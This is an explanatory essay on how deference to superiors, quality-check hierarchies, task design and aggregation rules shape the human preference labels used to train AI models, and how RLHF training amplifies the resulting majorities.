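People also copy their superiors when nobody pressures them to. Suppose a senior specialist and nine juniors must decide which of two answers, A or B, is better. Before anyone looks, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The senior is right 80% of the time and each junior 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They speak in turn, starting with the senior, and each wants only to be right.

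The senior says A. The first junior privately thinks B is better, and has to weigh that impression against the senior's:

odds that A is better = (0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) = 4 ÷ 2.33 = 1.71

That gives the senior a 63% chance of being right, so the junior says A. A junior who privately preferred A would also have said A, so the others learn nothing from this label. The next junior faces the same odds and also says A, as do the other seven. The group is therefore right exactly as often as the senior, 80% of the time.

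If the nine juniors had judged independently, a majority of them would have been right about 90% of the time. Adding the senior's independent vote, which should count about 1.6 times as much as a junior's, would raise this to about 93%. At that weight, the senior's vote can change the result only when the juniors split five to four.

Unanimous labels can also mislead later readers. A reader who assumed the ten matching labels were independent judgments would put the odds that A is better at about 8,200 to 1, when the actual odds are 4 to 1.

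Whether juniors copy a senior depends on how accurate they believe the senior is. If they assume from the job title that the senior is right 80% of the time, they copy even when the senior is right only 60% of the time. The group is then also right only 60% of the time, which is worse than each junior would have done alone.

### Who should speak first

An old remedy is to have junior members speak first. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, heard its lesser judges first in capital cases. The US Supreme Court used to vote in ascending order of seniority, largely to protect junior justices from pressure. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) analyze this practice mathematically in *Information aggregation in debate*, assuming that experts care only about looking well informed.

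In one model, experts take turns speaking about a yes-or-no question. Everyone knows how likely each expert is to be right, but the experts don't know whether they are good or bad at the job. When the truth eventually comes out, the labor market compares it with what each expert said and revises the expert's reputation. An expert whose private impression contradicts a strong prevailing view concludes that the impression is probably mistaken and that reporting it would probably harm their reputation. The expert therefore repeats the prevailing view. Listeners understand this, so they learn nothing from the statement.

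In the model, an expert who is right with probability r speaks honestly only while the probability of "yes", given everything said so far, is between 1 − r and r. For an expert who is right 70% of the time, that range is 30% to 70%.

Under this rule, letting the nine juniors speak before the senior helps only a little. The first two juniors report their own views. If they agree, the probability that they are right is about 84%. This exceeds both the juniors' limit of 70% and the senior's limit of 80%, so everyone else follows them, including the senior. If they disagree, their statements cancel out and the next two juniors are in the same position. The group ends up right about 84% of the time, compared with 80% when the senior speaks first and about 90% for a majority vote of the juniors' independent views.

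Letting juniors speak first can also be worse than another order. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an example with four experts, who could be the staff of an accounting firm judging whether a model's answer is acceptable. The trainee is right 62.5% of the time, the associate 64.3%, the manager 73.5% and the director 83.3%. If the first three privately find the answer acceptable and the director doesn't, the four impressions together make it 62.5% likely to be acceptable.

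If they speak in ascending order of seniority, the trainee and the associate both approve the answer, which raises the probability to 75%. This is just above the manager's limit of 73.5%, so the manager would approve whatever they privately thought, and the others learn nothing from the approval. The director then objects, the probability falls to 37.5%, and the group rejects the answer. If the director speaks third and the manager last, the director's objection lowers the probability from 75% to 37.5%. The manager can then give their own view, and their approval raises the probability to 62.5%. The group accepts the answer, which is the right decision given the evidence.

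When five or more experts of nearly equal skill speak in turn, no speaking order can bring out all the relevant information, because everyone else follows once the first two agree. Replacing a member with a more accurate one can even make the group's decisions worse, since the others have more reason to follow the better expert.

An alternative is to have everyone answer at the same time. In the model, this works perfectly when "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, but it can fail when one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose 70% of a model's drafts are acceptable, and a junior who is right 65% of the time privately thinks a draft is bad. The draft is still more likely to be acceptable than not, so a junior who wants to look competent approves it even without seeing anyone else's label.

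Hearing a senior's view first would sometimes help this junior to be honest. If a senior who is right 80% of the time rejects the draft, the chance that it is acceptable falls to about 37%, which is within the junior's limits. The junior's approval would then raise that chance to about 52%, so their honest opinion makes a difference. Hiding other people's labels therefore doesn't guarantee that people will label honestly.

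These results depend on experts not knowing how good they are. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, people tend to follow an instruction because it contains information, but those who privately know how accurate their own information is may defy it to look able. An ambitious junior might then disagree with a senior too often. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model also assumes that the truth eventually comes out. If it never does, as may happen with tone or style, a rater's reputation depends on what the manager thinks, as in Prendergast's model.

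### Experts who see one another's scores

Field experiments suggest that experts change their judgments after seeing other people's, though less mechanically than in these models. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty members to review 47 research proposals. After reviewers had scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them a made-up range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers. The range was always entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score.

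Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews, nearly always toward the invented scores and usually by one point on an eight-point scale. In a control group, reviewers saw only their own score again and could revise it, but none did. Reviewers didn't know who the others were, and only the staff who ran the competition could see who had changed a score, so the experiment mostly measured informational influence.

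Status affected how often reviewers yielded. The most highly cited tenth changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others, after adjustment for career stage, confidence and other factors. Their scores were not noticeably closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores on the same proposal, which was the only available measure of judgment. Women changed their scores about 13 points more often than men, and the difference was largest in male-dominated fields. If a company let its raters revise their labels after seeing one another's, the average could move toward the views of those who yield least, even if every rater's label counted equally.

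After seeing other scores, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. Higher and lower scores had about equal influence on scores in the middle of the scale, which the researchers could contradict in either direction.

Ferwerda and Bauer (2022), in *To Flip or Not to Flip*, found a similar asymmetry in an online experiment where people in the UK and India built a playlist with four other group members, who were really bots. Participants rated a song, saw the others' ratings and could then revise their own. They were much less willing to switch from a negative rating to a positive one than the other way around, and people in the UK conformed much less than people in India. A song needed everyone's approval to join the playlist, so some participants may have dropped their support because it could no longer change the outcome. The experiment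 resembles feedback on style because there was no correct answer, but no group member outranked another.

Speaking order had no detectable effect in a much larger experiment. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied 1,544 papers submitted to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. For 755 papers chosen at random, they asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion and then invited the least favorable to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened the discussions had initially given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

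The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group with favorable opening speakers and 25% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that the opening speaker swayed the others. Reviewers moved toward the average of their initial scores, whoever spoke first.

One likely reason is that every reviewer had submitted a written review before the discussion began, like the students who wrote down their answers in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The juniors in the herding example had not committed to a view before they heard the senior. Stelmakh and colleagues also chose the opening speakers for their extreme scores, not their seniority, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when a boss speaks first. They cite a 1991 experiment by Dubrovsky and colleagues in which group members' status and the opinion of whoever first proposed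 a solution affected the final decision. The first speakers had volunteered, so their influence may have come from being more assertive.

Discussion can also increase agreement without making judgments more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussing a case increased agreement within pairs, but not between reviewers from different pairs. Kappa within each pair would have risen, although the reviewers were probably no closer to the right answer.

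### Superiors in medicine

Medical training offers evidence from a real hierarchy, though much of it comes from small studies or concerns conformity in general. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* reviews two simulation experiments. In one, medical students on clinical placements practiced drawing fluid from a model knee, and most put the needle in the wrong place after seeing needle holes there. In the other, most medical and nursing students reported incorrect vital signs after hearing the experimenters' accomplices report them. Students had no reward or punishment to expect from the needle holes, so the knee experiment probably shows informational influence.

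*Facing hierarchy* describes a situation much closer to disagreeing with a boss. Eight obstetrics residents (doctors in specialist training) took part in a simulated birth in which their supervising physician deliberately made a dangerous decision. Some residents disagreed indirectly by only reporting the clinical facts, while others presented the facts in a way meant to change the supervisor's mind. A rater who can only choose thumbs up or thumbs down can't hint at a problem like this, and has to either contradict the boss or approve the answer. With eight residents and no comparison group, the study can't show how often people stay silent because of rank.

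A 2025 survey of 81 trainees, *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, asked how likely they would be to speak up if a colleague accidentally broke sterile technique. About 67% said they would probably or certainly speak up to a nurse, and 57% to an attending radiologist, a fully qualified specialist. The survey attributes this pattern to hierarchy, but the figure for a fellow resident was 56%, so formal rank alone doesn't explain the answers. The answers also show what trainees expect to do, not what they do.

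Experimenters also find it hard to imitate a superior's authority. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, actors played physicians whom the students could obey or challenge. The researchers had told the actors to be authoritative, but they tended to be dismissive instead, and the staff running the simulation wondered whether this made the actors easier to challenge. Unlike a real manager, an actor also has no say in a participant's career after the simulation ends.

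None of these experiments varied whether people rating a model's answers could see their boss's label. Such an experiment would measure the deference rate: among labels that would differ from the boss's if raters couldn't see it, the share that change to match it when they can. The 47% that Teplitskiy and colleagues found is not a deference rate, because their reviewers were responding to anonymous strangers and usually moved by only one point. The rate could be higher with a real manager, because the manager controls pay, or lower if raters doubt the manager's expertise.

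## How instructions, quality checks and final decisions pass authority down

A rater who never gives in to a superior can still end up supplying the superior's label, because other people choose the question and can change the answer afterward. The best evidence comes from research on firms that label data for outside clients. These firms mostly labeled images, so applying the findings to chatbot feedback is an extrapolation.

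Suppose the bank from the earlier examples hires such a firm to rate its assistant's drafts. One draft gives a customer 60 days to dispute a charge instead of 90. The draft passes through several people, most of whom can overrule the rater.

| Person | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of disputes at the bank (the client) | What counts as a good reply | Superiors at the bank |
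| Project manager at the rating firm | How to put the client's wishes into written instructions | The client |
| Rater | The first label | Everyone else in this table |
| Quality checker | Whether the first label stands | Senior checker, project manager, client |
| Senior checker or team lead | Whether a sample of the checked labels stands | Project manager, client |
| Client, on delivery | Whether to accept the batch | Nobody at the rating firm |

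The head of disputes believes the limit is 60 days and writes that in the brief, and the project manager copies it into the instructions. A rater who knows the real limit marks the draft as wrong. The checker compares the label with the instructions, changes it to "correct" and records an error against the rater. The bank then trains its assistant on the head's mistake, although the rater never deferred. If the firm stores only final labels, nobody can later distinguish this rater from one who believed the limit was 60 days.

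### Clients' categories and raters' doubts

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two labeling firms. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, many from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger labeling firms and with staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

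In one project, the Sofia firm labeled photos for a facial recognition model. The client emailed raters instructions to mark each face as male or female, choose an age band, and choose one of seven ethnic labels, such as "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The list had no separate label for people from the Middle East, where most of the raters came from. The rater who managed the project found the task easy and recalled no questions from colleagues. The founder said that when in doubt the firm would ask the client, and that "we usually obey everything that they say". The categories had already excluded the alternatives, so the client didn't need to overrule anyone about a particular face.

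A potential client once asked the Buenos Aires firm to count and classify vehicles in video from a gas station, and let the team choose the categories. The raters proposed categories, but their team leader and a quality analyst approved each addition. The team still tried to classify the vehicles the way the client would want. Some members worried about what the client expected, and the analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

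Raters took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to the team leader, then to the quality analysts and finally to the client. At both firms, raters more often settled doubts by asking a superior than by discussing them with one another. One reviewer recalled being certain about an interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded, "I had been wrong all along", apparently taking the client's correction as evidence of her mistake and not just as an order.

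Miceli and colleagues argue that this structure imposes the client's view on the data while making that view seem self-evident. They also found that raters felt overwhelmed without clear instructions and that the hierarchy helped orient them. The interviews in Sofia may understate raters' objections because the founder proposed the interviewees and many of them spoke limited English.

### Checkers who outrank raters

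Checking was stricter at the firms described in *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022). Between December 2020 and July 2021, the researchers interviewed 25 raters in India, 10 managers of labeling work in several countries, and 12 AI practitioners who used labeled data. Most of the raters had worked on images for self-driving cars.

Each team had about one quality checker for every four or five raters, and the checkers examined every attribute in every file. A senior checker or team lead then inspected a random sample, and the project manager made a final check before delivery. By then accuracy was usually about 98%. Some raters said their firms demanded zero errors.

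Checkers outranked raters but often had little more experience. Raters typically became checkers after about six months, and one after three. A checker might therefore know the firm's instructions well without knowing much more about the images than a rater.

A client rejected one team's labels for roadside grass because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines hadn't asked for. One of the team's raters argued that the distinction sometimes made no difference. If a fence stood between the road and the grass, he said, the car would keep a safe distance from the fence anyway. The people above him dismissed the objection as laziness. The client may have had other uses for the distinction, but nobody seems to have weighed the rater's argument.

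Only one of the 25 raters described a design suggestion that the client adopted. It was a magnifying-glass icon for the labeling software, so it didn't challenge anyone's judgment of an image. Wang and colleagues found that raters' suggestions more often had no effect, although firms had hired the raters partly for their technical education.

Disagreeing with a checker also took up working time. Raters had to redo rejected work the next day, and the corrections didn't count toward the daily target. Even raters who were sure they were right had a reason to give the label the checker would accept.

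### How accuracy scores teach raters to predict the checker

Many firms turn these corrections into a score for each rater. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two labeling centers in smaller Indian cities and towns for *Making Data Work Count*. One researcher spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, watching the work and talking with 30 raters, eight team leads and seven managers. The researchers also held nine longer interviews with senior staff. Some of the work resembled feedback on a model's outputs, because raters checked bills that an automated checkout system had prepared for shoppers.

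Entry-level raters worked under senior raters who checked their labels, and team leads reported to managers. Whenever a senior rater changed a label, the center recorded the original as the rater's error, and these errors determined the rater's accuracy rate. The center combined accuracy with productivity and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill covered how compliant raters were, whether they helped teammates and how often they asked for time off.

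Scoring raters on how often they match the checker rewards them for predicting the checker's decisions. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a reply is wrong but thinks there is a 70% chance that the checker will approve it. The rater has a 70% chance of a match by approving the reply and only a 30% chance by rejecting it. Prendergast's model gives a similar result for pay that depends on a manager's opinion, but the checker can have this effect without directly controlling anyone's pay.

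Gold labels create the same pressure. Raters usually don't know which items have them, so to protect their scores they have to predict the official answer on every item, including those nobody checks.

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which raters marked personal information in several languages. Candidates needed a quality score of at least 85% to start production work. A quality assurance team and then quality managers monitored them afterward, and the managers used the scores to decide whom to retrain, remove or give more tasks. The software showed the quality rubric only to reviewers, so raters had to learn the standard partly from how reviewers judged them.

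A cutoff like this can exclude people who answer correctly. Suppose 16 of 100 yes-or-no gold labels are wrong. A candidate who answers every item correctly matches only 84 of the labels and misses an 85% cutoff, while one who has learned to reproduce the mistakes scores 100%.

Accuracy scores also give raters a reason to avoid difficult items. Suppose a rater has matched the checker on 95 of 100 items, and the next item has an 80% chance of a match. Labeling it gives an expected score of

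(95 + 0.8) / 101 = 94.9%

If a rater with a score of 95% skips an item, the score stays at 95%. Raters therefore gain by skipping any item whose chance of a match is below their current score, which gives the most accurate raters the most reason to skip.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed a rater who had to decide whether two products were the same but couldn't tell whether one of them was a movie or a video game. Her coworkers weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the item because lower accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. The client thus lost a label on the kind of case where human judgment was most useful.

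The centers recorded each label as one person's work, but raters regularly turned their screens toward a neighbor and asked for advice. This probably improved many labels, but it also means that matching labels from neighbors may not be independent.

More recent research suggests that this pressure also exists outside these firms. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling published between 2020 and 2025. Some of these papers describe workers, particularly in the Global South, who guessed "what the requester wants" instead of giving their own view because they feared not being paid. The review collects other researchers' findings, so it doesn't show how common this behavior is. Also, a manager who controls a salary has a different kind of power from a client who can refuse payment for a task.

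### When consistency is what the client wants

Clients can reply that they pay for consistent labels and that strict procedures produce them. If five raters disagree about where a scratch on a car ends, the model is trained on conflicting labels. The founder in Sofia blamed most labeling problems on differing interpretations, not laziness, and the firm held "alignment meetings" to standardize those interpretations.

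Coyne's extension role supports this reply on matters of style, such as whether to apologize, and the client's own gold labels are a suitable test of the raters there. The reply is weaker on facts such as the deadline, which raters can consistently get wrong. Strict procedures can also fail when raters should be applying the client's judgment but have to guess it, as the team in Buenos Aires did. Their labels may then agree because everyone made the same guess.

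Some procedures leave it unclear whose judgment raters should use. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but were not told whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. The resulting mix of standards may partly explain why raters often disagree. Anthropic's 2022 project relied on raters' own judgments but kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the channel diluted those judgments, although it may have been necessary in practice.

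Consistency therefore justifies overruling a rater about a convention, but not discarding the objection. A firm could deliver the label the client asked for and still report that several raters think the deadline is wrong. At the Indian centers, the daily reports to clients covered tasks completed, staff numbers and hours, with little room for what raters had noticed about the data.

### Google's contracted raters

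Press reports offer more direct evidence about feedback on chatbots, though they rely on workers who chose to talk to reporters. Google uses thousands of raters employed through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company, to judge its AI search summaries and the answers of its chatbot Gemini. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a 2025 Guardian investigation in which a researcher calls these raters "the middle rung: invisible, essential and expendable".

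According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, many of the raters face tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One rater said, "We had no idea where it was going". Raters who don't know what their ratings are for can't easily work out what the client would want when the guidelines don't cover a case. They can follow the wording of the guidelines or learn what the checkers accept.

Instructions can also require a label from someone who doesn't know the answer. In December 2024 Android Authority described a policy change that required Google's contracted raters to rate answers even on subjects they knew too little about, and to add a note saying so. Google responded that raters don't only review answers for content. A rater without medical training can judge whether a medical answer is clear, for example. But if training uses the rating without the note, it treats an uninformed judgment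 as an informed one.

Raising concerns may also be risky. Fortune (2025) reported that a task lead on a team of Google "super-raters" had circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. He alleged that GlobalLogic then introduced a new policy for internal social channels, deleted posts about working conditions and held a meeting to discourage more of them. Employees who expect trouble for discussing their pay may also hesitate to question the guidelines, although this dispute wasn't about labels.

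### Wording, layout and training

Experiments show that the people who design a rating task can change the labels without correcting any rater. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 US raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned the raters to five versions of the task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions.

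In one version, raters answered questions about both categories on a single screen. Two others used a separate screen for each question and differed in which question came first. In the last two, raters answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again with the other question.

| Version of the task | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
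| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs fewer clicks. A manager who chose it to save money would get a more permissive dataset without meaning to.

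The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, separately on the labels from each version. When the models judged new tweets for hate speech, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 on a scale similar to kappa. Their accuracy on offensive language, measured against labels from all five versions, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. The layout therefore affected what the models learned, but didn't give each one a clearly distinct standard.

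Training raters can have a larger effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose the vehicle in one clip makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1. In another, it makes three moves straight toward the goal without reaching it, scoring −3. The vehicle makes better decisions in the second clip, even though its score so far is lower.

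The researchers taught one group to prefer clips with higher scores and another to prefer clips with better decisions. A third group learned only how the game worked. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the untrained group did. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying the relevant number next to each clip also shifted people's choices, although nobody had told them to use it.

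Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or one about "better decision-making". Both questions moved choices in the intended direction, but only the one about immediate outcomes did so significantly. A bank might get a similar shift by asking which reply would please the customer now instead of which handles the dispute better.

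Following the instructions more closely didn't always produce a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward models on the choices and tested how well a vehicle guided by each one played the game. Training people to judge decisions led to near-perfect play more often than no training did. Training people to judge scores led to comparatively poor play, even though those people had learned the rule well. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering the right rewards from such judgments. If a manager had chosen that rule, checking whether raters followed it would not have revealed the problem.

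Neither experiment involved a boss, and the groups in the grid game were small. But the results show that instructions can change labels without threats or offers of promotion, because people try to answer the question they are asked.

### Agreement among a company's own experts

Employees who rate their own company's model may have no outside client, but someone still has to decide what a good answer is. Databricks described a case where three experts at one company rated the same output: one gave it a 1, another a 5, and the third was neutral. Discussion showed that they had interpreted the criteria differently.

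Databricks recommends that experts label a small batch, measure their agreement and resolve differences before labeling more. It says companies that work this way have reached agreement scores as high as 0.6, compared with a typical 0.3 for outside labeling services. Databricks sells software for building automated judges from such labels, so it has an interest in the method's success.

The higher score could mean that the criteria became clearer. If one expert thought a 5 meant "factually correct" and another thought it meant "ready to send to a customer", a short discussion could remove the confusion without changing anyone's opinion of the answer. But the score would also rise if the most senior person explained their rating and the others adopted it. Databricks doesn't report the experts' ranks or who moved toward whom. Hofer and colleagues' experiment on medical reviewers is a reason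 for caution about agreement reached through discussion.

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 12 whose creators held such meetings only to resolve disagreements and 10 whose creators used them to refine the guidelines. Refining the guidelines produces a rule that other people can read, apply and criticize, while a meeting that only settles disputed items may leave no record except the final labels.

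An adjudicator can also leave a record of the reasons for a decision. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three raters compared pairs of AI-written research reports. When they reached no majority, or their disagreement pointed to real ambiguity, an expert with a doctorate in the field decided the label. The expert had to identify the decisive criteria and choose a label consistent with the written guidelines. The project fixed the raters' pay in advance, regardless of their labels, which removed one reason to guess the expert's view.

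Munir and colleagues are more suspicious of high agreement and argue that reaching it requires eliminating divergent raters or labels. This goes too far, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. Their review cites research from conflict zones in which raters disagreed on as much as 71% of hate speech, and the differences could be resolved only through discussion among local experts, who could explain context that others had missed.

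A new employee's labels could help distinguish between the two explanations for the higher scores at Databricks' customers. If the criteria became clearer, a new employee who reads them should mostly agree with the experts on drafts that the group never discussed. If the experts merely followed the most senior person, the new employee should agree with them much less, unless someone passes on that person's opinions.

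## How a hierarchy's labels become one set of model preferences

Labels from people of different ranks usually go into the same pool, and training turns them into one set of scores. How a company counts the labels can determine whose preferences the model learns, even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose a support department has one director, three team leads and 16 agents. They compare two styles for the replies that an AI model drafts to customers. Style A is brief and doesn't apologize, while style B is warm and apologizes. If everyone labeled honestly, the director, two leads and four agents would choose A, and the other lead and 12 agents would choose B, so B would win 13 to 7. The formulas applied to this example below are the ones that common training methods use.

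### Three ways for style A to win

The director praises style A at a staff meeting, and six of the 12 agents who prefer B then label A as better. A now wins by 13 to 7. Counting everyone who disagreed with the director, six of 13 people switched, a deference rate of 46%. Four switches would have been enough for A to win, by 11 to 9.

A can also win with honest labels if senior people supply more of them, because standard training counts labels rather than the people who gave them. Suppose the company treats every reviewed draft as a label, and the director and leads each review five drafts for every one that an agent reviews. The three senior people who prefer A supply 15 labels, and the lead who prefers B supplies five. The agents add four for A and 12 for B, so A wins by 19 to 17, although most of the department still prefers B. If the senior people had given four labels each, A and B would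 have tied at 16.

Finally, the company can give the director's label extra weight, as some researchers have done for experienced reviewers in code-review models. The other labels are six for A and 13 for B, so the director's has to count for more than seven ordinary labels for A to win. At eight, A wins by 14 to 13. Even that is less weight than an adjudicator who settles every disagreement has, since the adjudicator's weight is unlimited.

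A company that chooses how much weight to give each person's labels has to write those weights down, so people can argue about them. Some people contribute more labels than others, often because they happen to review the most drafts, and deference to superiors may leave no record.

### How training amplifies a majority

After the six agents defer, 65% of the labels favor A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that gives A a 65% chance of winning is

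gap = ln(13/7) = 0.62

where ln is the natural logarithm. At this stage the disagreement is still visible, because the reward model predicts that 35% of labels would go to B.

The language model doesn't reproduce that split. If β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible model has

odds of writing A rather than B = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

If the starting model writes both styles equally often and β is 0.1, the odds are exp(6.2), or about 490 to 1, so the trained model writes A about 99.8% of the time.

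When β is small, training penalizes the model only slightly for moving away from its starting point, so the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even if the gap in score is slight. That gap is the logarithm of the ratio of votes, so dividing it by β raises the ratio to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the ratio stays at 13 to 7 and the model writes A 65% of the time. When β is 0.1, training raises the ratio to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a model trained on an 80–20 split gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

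| How the labels came about | Labels for A and B | Replies in style A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels honestly, once | 7 to 13 | 35% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Six agents defer | 13 to 7 | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Senior staff give five labels each | 19 to 17 | 53% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| The director's label counts as eight | 14 to 13 | 52% | 68% | Over 99.9% |

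At a typical β, the model therefore goes from almost never writing A to almost always writing it when six people defer. Training amplifies an honest majority's preference in the same way, so style A nearly disappears in the first row although a third of the department prefers it. Without a drift penalty, the best model always writes the highest-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, so minority preferences have no effect.

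The result also depends on how often the starting model wrote A. If it wrote A only once in 1,000 replies, the 13–7 vote would raise A to about a third of replies at β = 0.1. If it never wrote A, no number of votes could change that, because the formula multiplies the starting odds. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version of this problem "preference collapse". A company whose staff want a style that the starting model rarely produces may therefore need to show it examples first.

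Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the drift penalty, which uses one number both to keep the model close to its starting point and to keep its answers varied. They give each purpose its own weight. If the weight on variety is 1 and the starting odds are equal, the best model would match the department's 65–35 split.

In their experiments, answer quality began to fall at high settings, and a setting between the standard one and a proportional one worked best. They suggest noise may be part of the reason. Raters disagree on about 37% of the pairs in the dataset they used, and if much of that disagreement is random error, favoring the majority removes mistakes.

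A company may also want amplification. Customers could find it odd to get a warm reply on Monday and a curt one on Tuesday, so the department may need a model that writes in one style 99.8% of the time. But a few changed labels can decide which style that is. The formula describes an ideal result, and a real model won't match these percentages exactly because its training data and computing time are limited.

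### Voting before training

Developers often take a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. The data then records the same result whether a response won 11 to 9 or 20 to 0, so the reward model cannot learn from that comparison that people disagreed.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where they had at most slight preferences. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, so most were not simple errors.

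The researchers then trained reward models and compared their scores for the two answers in each pair. One model, trained on majority votes to predict ratings from 1 to 5, scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed. The average gap was still 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label didn't fix this. When a department is divided, a real reward model may therefore separate the answers more sharply than the gap of 0.62 suggests.

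Majority votes can also combine into a set of labels that no one would choose. The agents might win on whether to apologize and the director's side on how long a reply should be, producing short apologies that no one in the department likes. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave language models examples of people's labels for emotions and moral themes, then tested how well the models labeled new texts. The models tended to match individual raters better than they matched the majority labels. They were shown the examples in their prompts rather than trained on them, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

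### How a third style changes the winner

Style A can win even if everyone labels honestly, no one labels a pair twice, and all labels count equally. Suppose the company adds style C, a standard form letter, and everyone compares every pair. The 13 people who prefer B rank the styles B, A, C. The other seven dislike apologies so much that they rank the styles A, C, B.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
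| A against B | B wins, 13 to 7 |
| A against C | A wins, 20 to 0 |
| B against C | B wins, 13 to 7 |

B beats both A and C, but A gets 27 votes in total, B gets 26 and C gets seven. The Borda count, a rule from voting theory, ranks options by their average share of the votes against the others, so it puts A first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't observe, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. They call these differences "hidden context" and give the rater's identity as one example. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up. Under those conditions, the reward model would score A slightly above B, and with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the language model would write A about two-thirds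 of the time.

Whoever chooses the styles to compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's label. If the company removes C, B wins again.

Raters can exploit the same rule. Suppose the seven people who prefer A actually like B better than the form letter. If they say so, B wins 33 votes to 27, but if they pretend to prefer the form letter, A wins 27 to 26. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. In a company, a director could probably organize this more easily than a group of agents.

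Pooled comparisons can also harm a minority, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but seriously harms the few who need the grant. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

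They also tested what happens when raters use different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness labels 4%, and one trained on both 25%. A company could get a similar compromise by accident if its managers judged replies by legal risk and its agents by customer satisfaction.

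One proposed method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and a wide range suggests that hidden context affects the labels. This could reveal an honest disagreement between managers and agents. It would be less useful for detecting deference, because if every agent copied the director, the labels would show no disagreement.

### Random errors and one-way pressure

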